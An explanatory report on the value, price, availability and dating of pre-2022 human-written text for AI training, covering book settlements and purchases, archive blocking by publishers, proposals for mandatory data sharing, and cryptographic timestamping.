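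The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) counts 482,460 works, so the fund comes to about $3,100 for each. Authors and publishers share what remains after lawyers' fees and other costs. The court judged the amount per work against statutory damages for copyright infringement, noting that it was four times the usual $750 minimum. A jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or nothing if Anthropic had won.

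The terms of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement do not resemble those of a sale. Every eligible book earns the same amount, whatever its length. To qualify, a book had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which has no bearing on how useful it is for training. The owners gave up claims over past copying only and can still sue over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*, which leaves it with less text than before. The company says it never used the LibGen books to train a model that earned money.

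The payment is compensation rather than a market price, which either side could have refused before any copying took place. The amount depends on the damages Anthropic faced and its chance of losing at trial. Almost all the books must predate ChatGPT, because Anthropic took them from collections dating from 2021 and 2022, but their age did not affect the amount.

### The bulk orders of 2026

In 2026 secondhand booksellers began to report large orders from anonymous buyers. One dealer in foreign-language books told the news site 404 Media that sales had changed dramatically in April. The orders seemed random, and the buyers ignored normal prices. On a forum run by Alibris, an online marketplace for used books, a manager confirmed that there were "a couple of new bulk buyers".

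ISBNdb, which maintains a database of ISBNs, the identifying numbers behind the barcodes on books, offered on its website to find between 1,000 and a million printed books for AI developers. It wrote that books from before the era of language models were "structurally guaranteed" to be free of AI text. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* reports that the company also presented them as safe from data poisoning, in which someone plants text to sabotage a model. ISBNdb promised to keep buyers' names secret and admitted that "the optics problem is real".

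404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported ISBNdb's offer, the most explicit sales pitch for pre-2022 text, in July. Its headline said companies were buying the books because they were free of "AI slop". Nine days later, ISBNdb took the pages down. 404 Media then reported that the company said it had "never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and called the offer "a test of market interest".

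Around the same time, Dutch booksellers received an email from a company called 2077AI. Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem, took it for spam. A spreadsheet listed 3,001 titles, mostly from 2020 and 2021, by academic publishers such as Elsevier, Routledge, Wiley and Emerald. The email asked for prices and the cost of shipping to China but never mentioned AI (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*). 2077AI did not answer questions about the email. Booksellers in Germany and Switzerland also reported odd bulk orders. Zoom Books, a Canadian company named in some of the reports, denied any link to AI and said the purchases were part of its ordinary resale and recycling business.

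A bookseller who received an order for about 1,000 books on Biblio, another marketplace, agreed to hide a tracking device in one of them for 404 Media. The parcel went to VGT3, an Amazon site in Las Vegas where staff cut up and scan books (404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). Amazon said it buys books through commercial channels to improve its products and services. Anthropic likewise says it buys books on the ordinary market, and that it does not acquire or destroy rare ones.

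An anonymous worker described the site in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. Some of the books were library discards, and others were new and still sealed. The stock included German and Russian books, pallets of Japanese ones, and papers presented to the British Parliament. Staff scanned barcodes to weed out duplicates, and 20 to 25 machines then scanned the loose pages. The worker did not mention sorting by date.

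### What a million tokens costs

These sums are easier to compare as prices per million tokens. Ten books make a million tokens at 100,000 tokens per book, the figure used earlier for the world's printed books.

If Anthropic's "tens of millions" of dollars for scanned books means $30 million and its "millions" of books means three million, each book cost $10, or $100 per million tokens at 100,000 tokens per book. The true figure could easily be half or three times as much, and scanning may have added to it.

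Revenue from Wiley's Nexus service gives a rough licence price. Nexus sells AI licences for 41 other publishers, which together have nearly 100,000 book titles. It brought in $19 million in the 2026 fiscal year, or about $190 per title and $1,900 per million tokens. Some of that money paid for journals and videos, which inflates the estimate, but developers may have licensed only some of the books, in which case the price per book would be higher. The total may also combine payments from several buyers, and if four developers had shared it equally, each would have paid about $475 per million tokens.

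| Payment | Per book | Per million tokens | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondhand book for scanning | About $10 | About $100 | A copy to scan and keep in-house |
| Licence through Wiley's Nexus service | About $190 | About $1,900 | Permission and ready-made files |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement | About $3,100 | About $31,000 | An end to claims over past copying |

The licence costs much more than the secondhand book, although both provide human writing and the book is more likely to be old. Developers pay part of the difference for convenience, since a publisher's digital files have no scanning errors, and probably pay the rest for legal certainty. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges or courts outside the United States, and a developer with a licence need not worry about how they will rule. Wiley and Emerald titles appear on the Dutch list, which suggests that at least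 one buyer was willing to try the cheaper option.

All of these prices are too high for buying a whole training corpus. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would cost $3.3 billion at the secondhand price, if enough different books existed, and about $63 billion at the licence price. Developers take most of their text from the web without paying, and pay for material they think is better or can't get otherwise.

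Reddit's fee is hard to convert into a price per token because it covers a continuing supply of posts and display rights as well as training. Google pays roughly $60 million a year, which would buy about six million secondhand books at $10 each. If Google mainly wanted text with human authors and an early date, books would be a much better bargain.

### Does anyone pay for the date?

A clean test of whether AI developers pay more for pre-2022 text would compare the prices of two sets of text that differ only in age, such as the 2021 and 2025 volumes of one journal under the same licence. No company has published prices for such a pair. Most of the available evidence suggests that developers buy archives for other reasons.

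In the big licences, buyers pay to keep receiving new text. This makes sense even if AI-generated text is a serious problem, because old text goes out of date. Reddit sells to both Google and OpenAI, and Wiley to four developers, so exclusivity doesn't explain the prices.

The book purchases look more like an attempt to collect everything. According to a 404 Media passage that FlowingData quotes, some booksellers believe that buyers are working through the list of ISBNs, partly because the very large orders never include rare books without one. Publishers only began to use ISBNs around 1970, so this method skips many books that are certain to be free of AI text. But it also helps avoid duplicates, so a buyer who cared about the date might still use it. Amazon's sealed books are also ambiguous, since they may be recent or may be unsold stock from before 2022.

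The Dutch list is harder to explain by reasons other than date. Its books came from the last two years before the strict cutoff, which are the years a buyer would choose to get current knowledge without any risk of AI text. Even on this reading, the buyer wanted text that was recent as well as human, since books from 1995 would do just as well if human authorship were the only concern. But 2077AI may already have had the older titles, or may have sent the Dutch dealers one part of a longer list arranged by year. Its other requests, if found, could show which explanation is right. Lists that continued into 2024 would rule out the cutoff as the reason, while a series of lists that all stopped at 2021 would make it the most likely one. The spreadsheet can't show a premium because it contained a request for prices and no offers.

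ISBNdb's offer is weak evidence for or against the idea that AI developers would pay more for books from before 2022. Someone at the company thought the date would appeal to developers, and the argument about model collapse is easy to make to buyers. But ISBNdb reported no customers and withdrew the offer because of bad publicity, so nobody learned whether developers would have paid more. The Next Web repeated the seller's argument when it wrote of such books that "the value is in the date."

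Old text could be useful and still sell for a low price. A developer has no reason to pay for a 2019 web snapshot that Common Crawl gives away. Used books carry a printed date, were mostly published before 2022, and cost around $100 per million tokens. A seller who wanted much more than that for ordinary prose would have to offer something besides its age.

That limit doesn't apply to private emails and messages, which nobody can buy secondhand. If developers pay a premium for text written before 2022, they are more likely to pay it for these collections, but the owners seldom publish their prices or say whether they sell.

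## Who controls the archives, and should holders have to share?

Anyone can still download enough pre-2022 text to train a large language model. Most restrictions introduced since 2023 limit access to newer writing on news sites and social media, though publishers now also want public archives to delete old articles. The large collections that newcomers cannot get are private, such as old email. Burden and colleagues want the law to require holders of old text to share it. Newcomers hardly need such a law to get text that is already public, and applying it to private text would expose people who never agreed to share anything.

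### What anyone can still download

Common Crawl is by far the largest open source of old text. It has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. The November 2026 snapshot has 2.2 billion pages. A company founded this year can download the 2019 snapshots on the same terms as OpenAI.

Wikipedia is just as open. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes files containing every saved version of every article, each with its date. A developer can therefore use a file downloaded today to rebuild the encyclopaedia as it stood on 31 December 2021, except for pages that editors have since deleted.

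Two large collections appeared in June 2025. Harvard's library released *Institutional Books*, which contains 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's shelves, or about 242 billion tokens. A group of academic and non-profit researchers published the *Common Pile*, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it that performed about as well as the first two generations of Meta's Llama at that size. Some of the *Common Pile* is newer than 2022, so anyone who wants only older text has to filter it.

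These collections carry much less copyright risk than ordinary web text, but they are much smaller. At four bytes per token, the *Common Pile* comes to roughly two trillion tokens, about a sixteenth of what DeepSeek used. A newcomer who wants to train at DeepSeek's scale still needs Common Crawl, which is full of copyrighted pages.

### What has closed since 2023

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, checked 14,000 websites that supply common training corpora. They found that in a single year, owners had barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, one of these corpora. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was 28%. Dow Jones, which publishes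 the *Wall Street Journal*, now blocks bots by default, according to White's *Dow Jones Blocks AI Bots by Default* (2026).

These restrictions apply to new visits. C4 itself dates from April 2019, and anyone can still download it.

Social media companies restricted access to their data at about the same time. Twitter, now called X, ended free access in early 2023 and shut a programme that let approved academics download up to ten million posts a month. Reddit cut off Pushshift, an independent archive that researchers relied on for bulk copies of Reddit posts, and began charging heavy users that July. Copies of Pushshift's older files still circulate on file-sharing networks, but a company that trained on them might face a lawsuit like the one Reddit filed against Anthropic.

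Old pages also disappear without anyone blocking them. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center tested just under a million addresses from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2013 to 2023 and found that a quarter no longer worked in October 2023. Among pages from 2013, 38% had gone, or a little under 5% a year. At that rate, about a fifth of the pages online at the start of 2022 would be gone by the end of 2026. The real loss is probably larger, because pages seem to vanish fastest when they are new and Pew counted a page as surviving even if its owner had rewritten it.

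Once a page is gone, an archive may hold the only copy, so it matters whether archives can keep what they have and continue collecting.

### Why publishers block the Wayback Machine

Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted 382 news sites that blocked at least one crawler linked to the Internet Archive in May 2026. In January they had counted 241, about 80% of which belonged to USA Today Co.

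The count shows what publishers want better than it shows what the Archive has lost, because it includes sites that block a crawler the Archive says it does not use. Part of the rise may come from a more thorough search, since Deck and Tameez added crawlers to their list after January and checked more sites by hand.

Publishers have several reasons for restricting the Internet Archive. *The New York Times*, which imposed a "hard block" in late 2025, says that AI companies use its articles on the Archive "in violation of copyright law to directly compete with us", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. A publisher that is suing AI companies over copying has an obvious interest in preventing them from getting its articles through the Archive. Robert Hahn of *The Guardian* worried most about the Archive's API, which lets software request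 pages automatically, and called it "an obvious place to plug their own machines into". *The Guardian* limited the Archive's access but did not block it completely, and worked out the details with the Archive.

Site owners also have financial reasons to restrict access. Fagan (2026) argues in *Training Data Governance* that AI summaries keep readers from visiting the sites the information came from, and that the lost income has led to paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits. Tori Noble, who defends open crawling on Techdirt, concedes that AI bots can slow a site down or knock it offline, and that some owners can't afford the server upgrades.

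It is unclear how much AI companies have copied through the Wayback Machine. No news publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles that way. Reddit, however, says that AI companies barred from scraping its site directly used the archived copies instead, and in August 2025 it restricted the Wayback Machine to its homepage for that reason, according to The Decoder's *Reddit says AI companies misused the Wayback Machine to scrape its content*. Reddit also cited privacy, since the Archive keeps posts that their authors have deleted (*New age of internet censorship* quotes the company's statement). Reddit sells access to the same posts, so its motives were partly commercial.

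Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, calls the publishers' fears "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He writes that the Internet Archive limits how fast anyone can fetch pages, filters requests and watches for new scraping patterns. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares blocking the Archive to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The comparison is fair to the Archive's purpose, but the Wayback Machine also holds recent articles that publishers still sell. Some libraries, including the Library of Congress, let software request digitised newspapers in large numbers, but those papers are mostly old and out of copyright.

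The archivists' best argument is that archives help readers hold publishers accountable. Publishers sometimes change articles without saying so, and the Wayback Machine is often the only place readers can see the earlier wording. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles. In a petition signed by more than 200 journalists, a newsletter editor in New York State wrote that he relies heavily on archived stories from local outlets that have closed or barely survive. Fortune (2026) reports that some outlets that block the Archive still use it in their own reporting.

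These blocks matter less for pre-2022 text than the headlines suggest. They prevent new copies, so journalists and historians of the 2020s stand to lose the most. Copies made in 2015 usually stay where they are, although a site's owner can ask the Archive to hide them. The Archive was also never a convenient source for a training corpus, because it limits bulk downloads.

### Demands that Common Crawl delete old pages

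Common Crawl builds its archive for bulk download, and publishers want it to delete the content it already holds as well as stop crawling. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, wrote to it on behalf of 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter telling Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content and to remove what it already held (Tobitt, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, 2026).

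The letter argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to ask for their work to be left out. It also accuses Common Crawl of promoting its data to companies whose products compete with the publishers'. Common Crawl has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though most of its funding has come from the family trust of its founder, Gil Elbaz.

Removing a page from Common Crawl's archives is difficult. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, explains that the organization stores pages in large archive files, which it cannot edit after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves unwanted addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools, but someone who downloads the whole file may still get the article.

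In July 2023, *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, which made up at least 16 million records in Common Crawl's data. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that many were still there and that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. According to PPC Land, a Times spokesperson said the newspaper understood that most had been removed and that the work was continuing. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denies lying and says the organization never claimed that removal was complete.

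If the publishers win and Common Crawl removes their articles from its old files, developers who downloaded those files years ago would still have the articles unless a court ordered them to delete their copies too. A company founded in 2027 could not get the articles from Common Crawl, so the removal would widen the gap between early and late entrants in access to news. Publishers can reply that newcomers are free to buy a licence, as publishers wanted the early entrants to do.

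| Collection | Text from before 2022 | Text written now |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Free in bulk, with some addresses hidden from its search tools | Free in bulk, but many news sites have opted out |
| Wikipedia | Free in bulk | Free in bulk |
| Reddit | Paid access, or unofficial copies | Paid access |
| News sites in the Wayback Machine | Mostly readable, page by page | Missing where a block works |
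| Email and private messages | Only the provider and its users | Only the provider and its users |

### The case for making holders share

Burden and colleagues, lawyers and AI researchers in Britain and Germany, argue that if model collapse proves serious, companies that collected text before 2022 will have an advantage that newcomers can't match. Newcomers can raise money for chips, electricity and staff, but the holders of old text may refuse to sell it.

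The advantage could also reinforce itself. Established AI companies produce much of the text that pollutes the web, and they produce more of it as their products become more successful. User ratings help them improve those products, while a newcomer without users can't easily build a product good enough to attract any. Burden and colleagues fear that a few companies could carry this lead into fields that depend on AI, such as healthcare.

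They want governments to act now, while it is still uncertain how bad the contamination will be.

### Why existing competition law offers little help

Burden and colleagues review the competition law of the European Union, which they consider the quickest regulator of digital markets so far, and find no existing rule well suited to requiring archive holders to share.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It could apply if an AI company paid an archive's owner not to license the text to anyone else, but it doesn't apply to a company that keeps its own data to itself. There is also little reason to apply it to the best-known licences, since Reddit and Wiley each sell to more than one developer. Authorities can require data sharing as a condition of approving a merger, but they can't use this power when no merger is proposed.

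Most demands for data would have to rely on Article 102, which bans the abuse of a dominant position. The claimant must show that the holder dominates a market, that it is shutting others out by withholding the data, and that it has no good reason for refusing. Holders can point to copyright, trade secrets or privacy. EU courts normally also require the claimant to show that the data are indispensable, meaning that no workable substitute exists. A newcomer who can download more than a decade of Common Crawl will struggle to show this.

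In a February 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the last condition for platforms that a dominant company had built for other firms to use. A private email archive is not built for other firms to use.

These cases are also slow. The European Commission opened its investigation into Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, and the final judgment came in 2024. Even a claimant who wins still has to argue over whether it gets a copy of the data, a connection to it, or only the chance to train on it where it is stored.

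Germany tried to make such claims easier in 2021 with Section 20(1a) of its competition act. If a business depends on data that another company holds, the company's refusal to provide access for reasonable payment can be unlawful, even if the company does not dominate a market. Burden and colleagues say the provision has yet to prove effective, perhaps because the likely claimants are startups funded by venture capital. Few of them would plan a business around a long lawsuit against a large technology company, and most would rather become its partner.

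The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of this by imposing duties in advance on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It has rules on data access, and Burden and colleagues think legislators could amend it fairly easily. But it does not deal with AI training directly. The Commission also decided in 2023 not to apply it to Gmail or Outlook, two of the largest stores of old private writing.

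### What authorities have done so far

Regulators and courts have started to address AI companies' access to data, though the known cases do not depend on the data's age. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into Google, partly over concerns that Google can train AI on videos from YouTube, which it owns, while YouTube's rules forbid rival developers to do the same.

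In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share parts of its search index and some data on users' searches with qualified competitors. He had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Burden and colleagues had hoped for a break-up of some large technology companies that might also separate those companies from their data, but Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Courts can therefore order a company to share data, but this order came almost five years after the government sued.

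The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share query and click data with competing search engines on fair terms. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do, including whether companies that offer AI chatbots qualify for the data. Search records from the past few years would help a chatbot find current pages, but they would not replace an archive of human prose.

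Rupprecht Podszun, a competition lawyer and one of Burden's co-authors, is not surprised by the slow start. Landymore quotes him saying governments are in a first phase of "shying away a bit from regulation" for the sake of innovation.

### A trusted holder with royalties

Since current law offers so little, Burden and colleagues suggest an international scheme. A trusted holder, perhaps an international organisation, would store whatever pre-2022 data it could get. A global fund would collect a royalty each time a developer trained on the data. The royalty would depend on how important the training was to a commercial product, and non-commercial research might pay nothing. Some of the money could go to the main contributors, and the rest would cover storage and security.

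Burden and colleagues use patent licensing as one model for sharing archives. When a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones, requires a patented invention, the patent's owner usually promises to license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A company with a large store of old text would likewise earn a fee but could not choose its customers. Burden and colleagues would base the fee on reasonable costs, so that a monopolist couldn't charge whatever it liked.

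The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on biological resources, is another precedent. A company that develops a product from another country's plants or microbes has to share the benefits with that country. A related treaty on crops is closer to a common archive. Breeders take seed from a shared pool under a standard contract, and some of them owe a percentage of later sales to a fund. Most of the fund's money has come from voluntary contributions, mainly from governments, and very little has come from royalties, so the precedent is not encouraging.

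For sensitive data, the proposal relies on federated learning. The holder trains a developer's model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, not the text. This protects against simple copying, but less well against a model that memorises a private message and later repeats it.

The trusted holder would also keep collecting newer text that it could verify as human. Burden and colleagues think even data from 2024 may be clean enough for training. That depends on how much contamination a developer can tolerate, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text rose from roughly 5% of web pages at the start of that year to 9% at the end.

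### How much of the advantage is real?

Early collectors of the public web have less of an advantage than the argument assumes. As estimated earlier, Common Crawl's old snapshots could supply enough text for a training run as large as DeepSeek's, and newcomers can download them as easily as established companies can. The established companies may have crawled some pages that Common Crawl missed, but nobody has shown that those pages make a better model.

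Social media is a stronger example. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, as long as users could object. Meta can therefore draw on many years of old posts that competitors are not allowed to crawl. That would give a competition authority something definite to investigate, and the posts were at least public.

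Private messages would add far more text, but they are a poor basis for a sharing law. Google says it does not train its Gemini models on the content of Gmail. If so, Gmail currently gives Google no advantage in training, and requiring Google to share it would put people's emails to a new use. WhatsApp has encrypted its messages since 2016 in a way that prevents Meta from reading them, so Meta has no readable archive to hand over.

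Consent is hard to get even when a user is willing to share. An email has at least two parties, and one can't consent for the others. Someone who wrote to a friend in 2012 had no reason to expect that a large company or its competitors would train a model on the email. Federated learning avoids copying the emails to a central server, but it doesn't solve this problem because the objection is also to their use.

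The need for a remedy also depends on how serious model collapse is. Most of the experiments described earlier suggest that developers can limit the damage by keeping some human text, and *Collapse or Thrive* reports further tests in which the outcome depended on how developers used their data. Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology thinks the danger of catastrophic collapse may be overstated. He still wants regulators to limit monopolies in AI, partly because having models from many companies would make collapse less likely. That is a reason for competition policy in general, which regulators could pursue without making anyone hand over an archive.

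Burden and colleagues' argument is more convincing for languages with little public text. Pre-2022 web text is already scarce in Chinese, and most languages have much less. For some of them, a local forum or social network may hold more good writing in that language than all of Common Crawl. A narrow duty to share the public posts on such platforms would help newcomers without exposing private messages.

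### Copyright owners and the risk of a single store

Compulsory sharing would also take away copyright owners' right to refuse, the source of publishers' bargaining power. *The New York Times* could sell its archive to Amazon because Amazon had reason to think it needed permission. If a public body offered the same articles at cost, few developers would pay more. Publishers are instead joining a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that the coalition had gained more than 40 new members.

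Dividing the royalties would be difficult. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the value of a single item at the training stage may be impossible to work out, and may be extremely small. Willison's website, for example, made up 0.0001% of C4. If a fund raised $100 million from a corpus with the same make-up and paid by the token, he would receive $100. Owners of smaller sites would get a few dollars or less, and finding and paying them could easily cost more than that. A fund that paid only large contributors would be cheaper to run, but most of its money would go to platforms and publishers instead of the people who wrote the text.

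Burden and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan has dangers. Unlike old steel on the seabed, a huge store of personal data could leak. An attacker could also plant false or harmful text in it, and every developer who relied on the store would train on that text. The institution would need money and political independence for decades.

Several separate copies would make tampering easier to detect, because anyone could compare them. That works well for public web pages, which people have already copied many times, but each extra copy of a private message could leak. Relying on a trusted holder would therefore be safest for the public text that newcomers can already get, and most dangerous for the private text they can't.

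### How AI use could spoil data for everyone

Market power is one reason for a government to step in. Another is that companies using AI may lower the value of the data that future models learn from. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), a working paper on the economist Zhifeng Cai's website, models this effect.

In each period, businesses try to match their product to some changing condition, such as demand, that none of them can observe directly. The closer the guess, the better the product:

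quality = best possible quality − (condition − guess)²

A business can have a person make the guess or pay for an AI to do it. Each has the same public information and makes one observation of its own. The AI also has the record of all past decisions, which the person lacks in the basic version of the model. The AI's guesses are therefore often better, but they depend more on the record and less on new information.

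Suppose public information and a person's own observation are equally reliable. The person's best guess then gives each of them half the weight. If an AI has the same two sources plus a historical record eight times as reliable as either, its best guess gives its own observation only a tenth of the weight. The AI's decision then goes into the record, but it adds less new information than a person's less accurate decision would, because it mostly repeats what the record already contained.

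Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. A business that switches to AI gets a better guess today and has no reason to care that it leaves a worse record for everyone else.

The paper estimates, from published experiments on models trained on AI output, that AI-generated data are worth only 8% as much as human data for learning something new. It then simulates a sudden fall in the price of AI. In the simulation, businesses at first switch completely to AI. As the record fills with AI decisions, the AI's guesses get worse, some businesses go back to people, and AI ends up with about 70% of production.

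The 8% figure is the weakest part. It comes from early experiments on collapse, mostly from 2023, whose results depend heavily on whether researchers keep the original human data. If AI-generated data were better than human data, as with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, the effect would reverse and more use of AI would improve the record. The paper's reasoning would then support subsidising AI instead of taxing it.

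Its advice also depends on competition. When many companies sell AI cheaply, businesses use too much of it, and a tax would correct this. A monopolist charges more, which limits AI use, and has a reason to protect the record because its own future products will learn from it. In the simulations, the monopolist restricts AI use too much, so a subsidy works better than a tax.

This complicates the case for compulsory sharing. The model implies that if sharing brought in more competitors and lowered prices, businesses would use more AI and the record would get worse faster. *Generative AI and Data Quality* even finds that limiting AI's access to historical data can leave society better off, because the AI then has to rely more on its own observations. Burden and colleagues, by contrast, want every developer to have wider access to old data.

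The model can't be used to choose between the two policies because every AI in it has the same complete record. This leaves out the problem that Burden and colleagues worry about most, a company with an archive that its competitors lack. Old data in the model also lose value as conditions change, so even a perfect store of pre-2022 records wouldn't replace people who keep adding new ones.

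## How can anyone prove that a text predates generative AI?

Old text can serve as a training reserve or a scientific control only if its date is reliable. The best evidence is a copy or digital fingerprint that someone other than the author recorded before the cutoff. Such records exist for many old web pages and printed books, but nobody can create them retroactively. Even a good record shows only that a text existed by a certain date, and human authorship has to be inferred from that date. This inference fails for text written since 2022, and no technical test can replace it.

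### Why the date on a page proves little

The dates on a web page or in a file's metadata are easy to change, and a page often keeps its original date after somebody rewrites it. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* gives the example of a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page on vaccine safety. The Wayback Machine captured it 879 times, and the captures contain four different versions of the text.

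Copies of old books can also contain later text. A Victorian novel may come with a new introduction, footnotes and a publisher's blurb, and a scan of the first edition may include a modern library stamp. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

### Archive captures, second copies and print

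A web archive records when its crawler saved each page, regardless of the date shown on the page. Such records have exposed forgeries. Craig Wright, who falsely claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, produced a backdated cryptographic key as evidence. The programmer Peter Todd notes that the key doesn't match the one in the Wayback Machine's January 2011 capture of bitcoin.org.

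A capture is only as trustworthy as the archive that holds it. Todd showed this in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* with doctored screenshots in which the Internet Archive appeared to hold old files proving that he was Nakamoto. He wrote that a bribed or threatened administrator could have put such files in the archive itself. This risk is serious for a single document worth millions of dollars, but it matters much less for a training corpus, because a forger would have to alter a huge number of pages to make any difference.

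Forgery is harder when someone else holds a second copy. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive run separate crawlers, so anyone backdating a page would have to tamper with both collections. Print offers similar protection, because many libraries hold the same 2019 newspaper and a forger would have to replace every copy. The year on a book's title page is weaker evidence, since anyone can print a false date, but a library's record of when it acquired the book can confirm it. Most web text never appeared in print, though, and many pages were captured only once.

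### How a cryptographic timestamp works

Cryptographic timestamping lets people date a file without trusting whoever stores it. Services have offered it since 1991, according to Starling Lab (2024), a research centre that works on authenticating digital records.

The process begins with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, so the owner of a private diary can publish the hash and keep the diary secret.

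Publishing millions of hashes separately would be expensive, so the program combines them in a Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left. For four files A, B, C and D, where + means writing one hash after the other:

hash AB = hash of (hash A + hash B)

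hash CD = hash of (hash C + hash D)

root = hash of (hash AB + hash CD)

The root depends on every file, so altering any of them would change it. The owner then publishes the root where nobody can alter it later. From 1995, a company called Surety did this in the classified notices of *The New York Times*. OpenTimestamps, Todd's system, puts the root in a transaction on Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger that many thousands of computers copy and check. Rewriting an old entry would mean redoing the vast computation behind all the later ones. Todd explained at the launch that the system is free to use because any number of timestamps can share one transaction.

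To check file C years later, a reader needs the file, hash D and hash AB. The reader hashes C, combines that hash with hash D to get hash CD, and combines hash CD with hash AB. If the final hash matches the published root, file C existed in exactly its present form when the root went into the ledger. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of files, as *timestamping through the Singularity* points out. Checking one file out of four takes two extra hashes, and checking one out of 750 million takes about 30.

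### Todd's timestamps and the "cryptographic ark"

In 2017 Todd timestamped about 750 million files in the Internet Archive, including books, films, music and software. The Archive already published a hash for each file, so he didn't need to download the files. He estimated that a separate Bitcoin transaction for each file would have cost $116 million in total, but a Merkle tree let him timestamp them all with one transaction.

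The strongest hashes available to Todd used SHA-1. Researchers could already create two files with the same SHA-1 hash, but that doesn't help anyone backdate a text. A forger would have to write a new file that matched a hash already on record, and nobody could do that when Todd wrote.

The project covered web pages only indirectly. The Archive stores many captures together in large crawl files, including some of Common Crawl's, and Todd timestamped each file as a whole. To check a single page, a reader needs the entire crawl file, and many of these files are not public. Todd hoped to timestamp captures individually, but the Wayback Machine already held over half a trillion of them and he would have needed the Archive's help.

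That help never came. In an exchange on the social network Mastodon, Todd blames the lack of progress on some Archive staff who want nothing to do with Bitcoin, and verpcr replies that the Archive has openly supported Bitcoin for years. By then, the page that offered the 2017 timestamps had been down for more than five years. The root is still in Bitcoin's ledger, but it is useless without the other hashes in the tree, so anyone who wants to use the timestamps has to find a saved copy of Todd's database.

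The journalist Benj Edwards proposed a more ambitious collection in an October 2020 article, *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here's how to protect it*. Edwards (2020) imagined a forger in 2045 who backs up a fake news clip from 2001 with dozens of fake articles in the style of real reporters. As a defence, he suggested a "cryptographic ark" that would hold digitised, timestamped copies of the 20th century's films, music, books, websites, software and periodicals. He gave 1 January 2022 as an example of a suitable date, which is also the strict cutoff for pre-2022 text.

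Todd's timestamps are the closest thing to such an ark, although they cover only what the Internet Archive had digitised by then. Building the ark now could still protect old material against future forgeries, but a timestamp from December 2026 can't show that a file is older than ChatGPT.

### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain date. The text may be much older, and *Time-stamping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that readers could mistake the timestamp for the date of writing. The post also distinguishes timestamps from digital signatures. A signature can show who vouches for the statement "I wrote this in 2023", but readers still have to decide whether to believe that person. A timestamp doesn't depend on anyone's word, but it doesn't identify the author.

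A timestamp also does not show that the content is genuine. Todd observes that if he had known in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming, he could have forged papers by its inventor and given them valid timestamps. Similarly, marketing copy that GPT-3 wrote in 2021 could have a valid timestamp from that year. Johnson (2021) argues in *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping* that timestamping his journal before AI could have generated it proves that a human wrote it. That claim is slightly too strong for November 2021, when GPT-3 was already commercially available. The claim would be much safer for a file that Todd timestamped in 2017, before even GPT-2 existed.

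A missing timestamp proves even less. Nick Doty, commenting on Badr's *We owe it to the future to certify the past*, points out that a forger can always say a video was one of the many that nobody timestamped. Todd's answer is to timestamp everything in a collection, so that a forged addition stands out. This works only if every item is included, and his first attempt missed a whole year of items and parts of two others.

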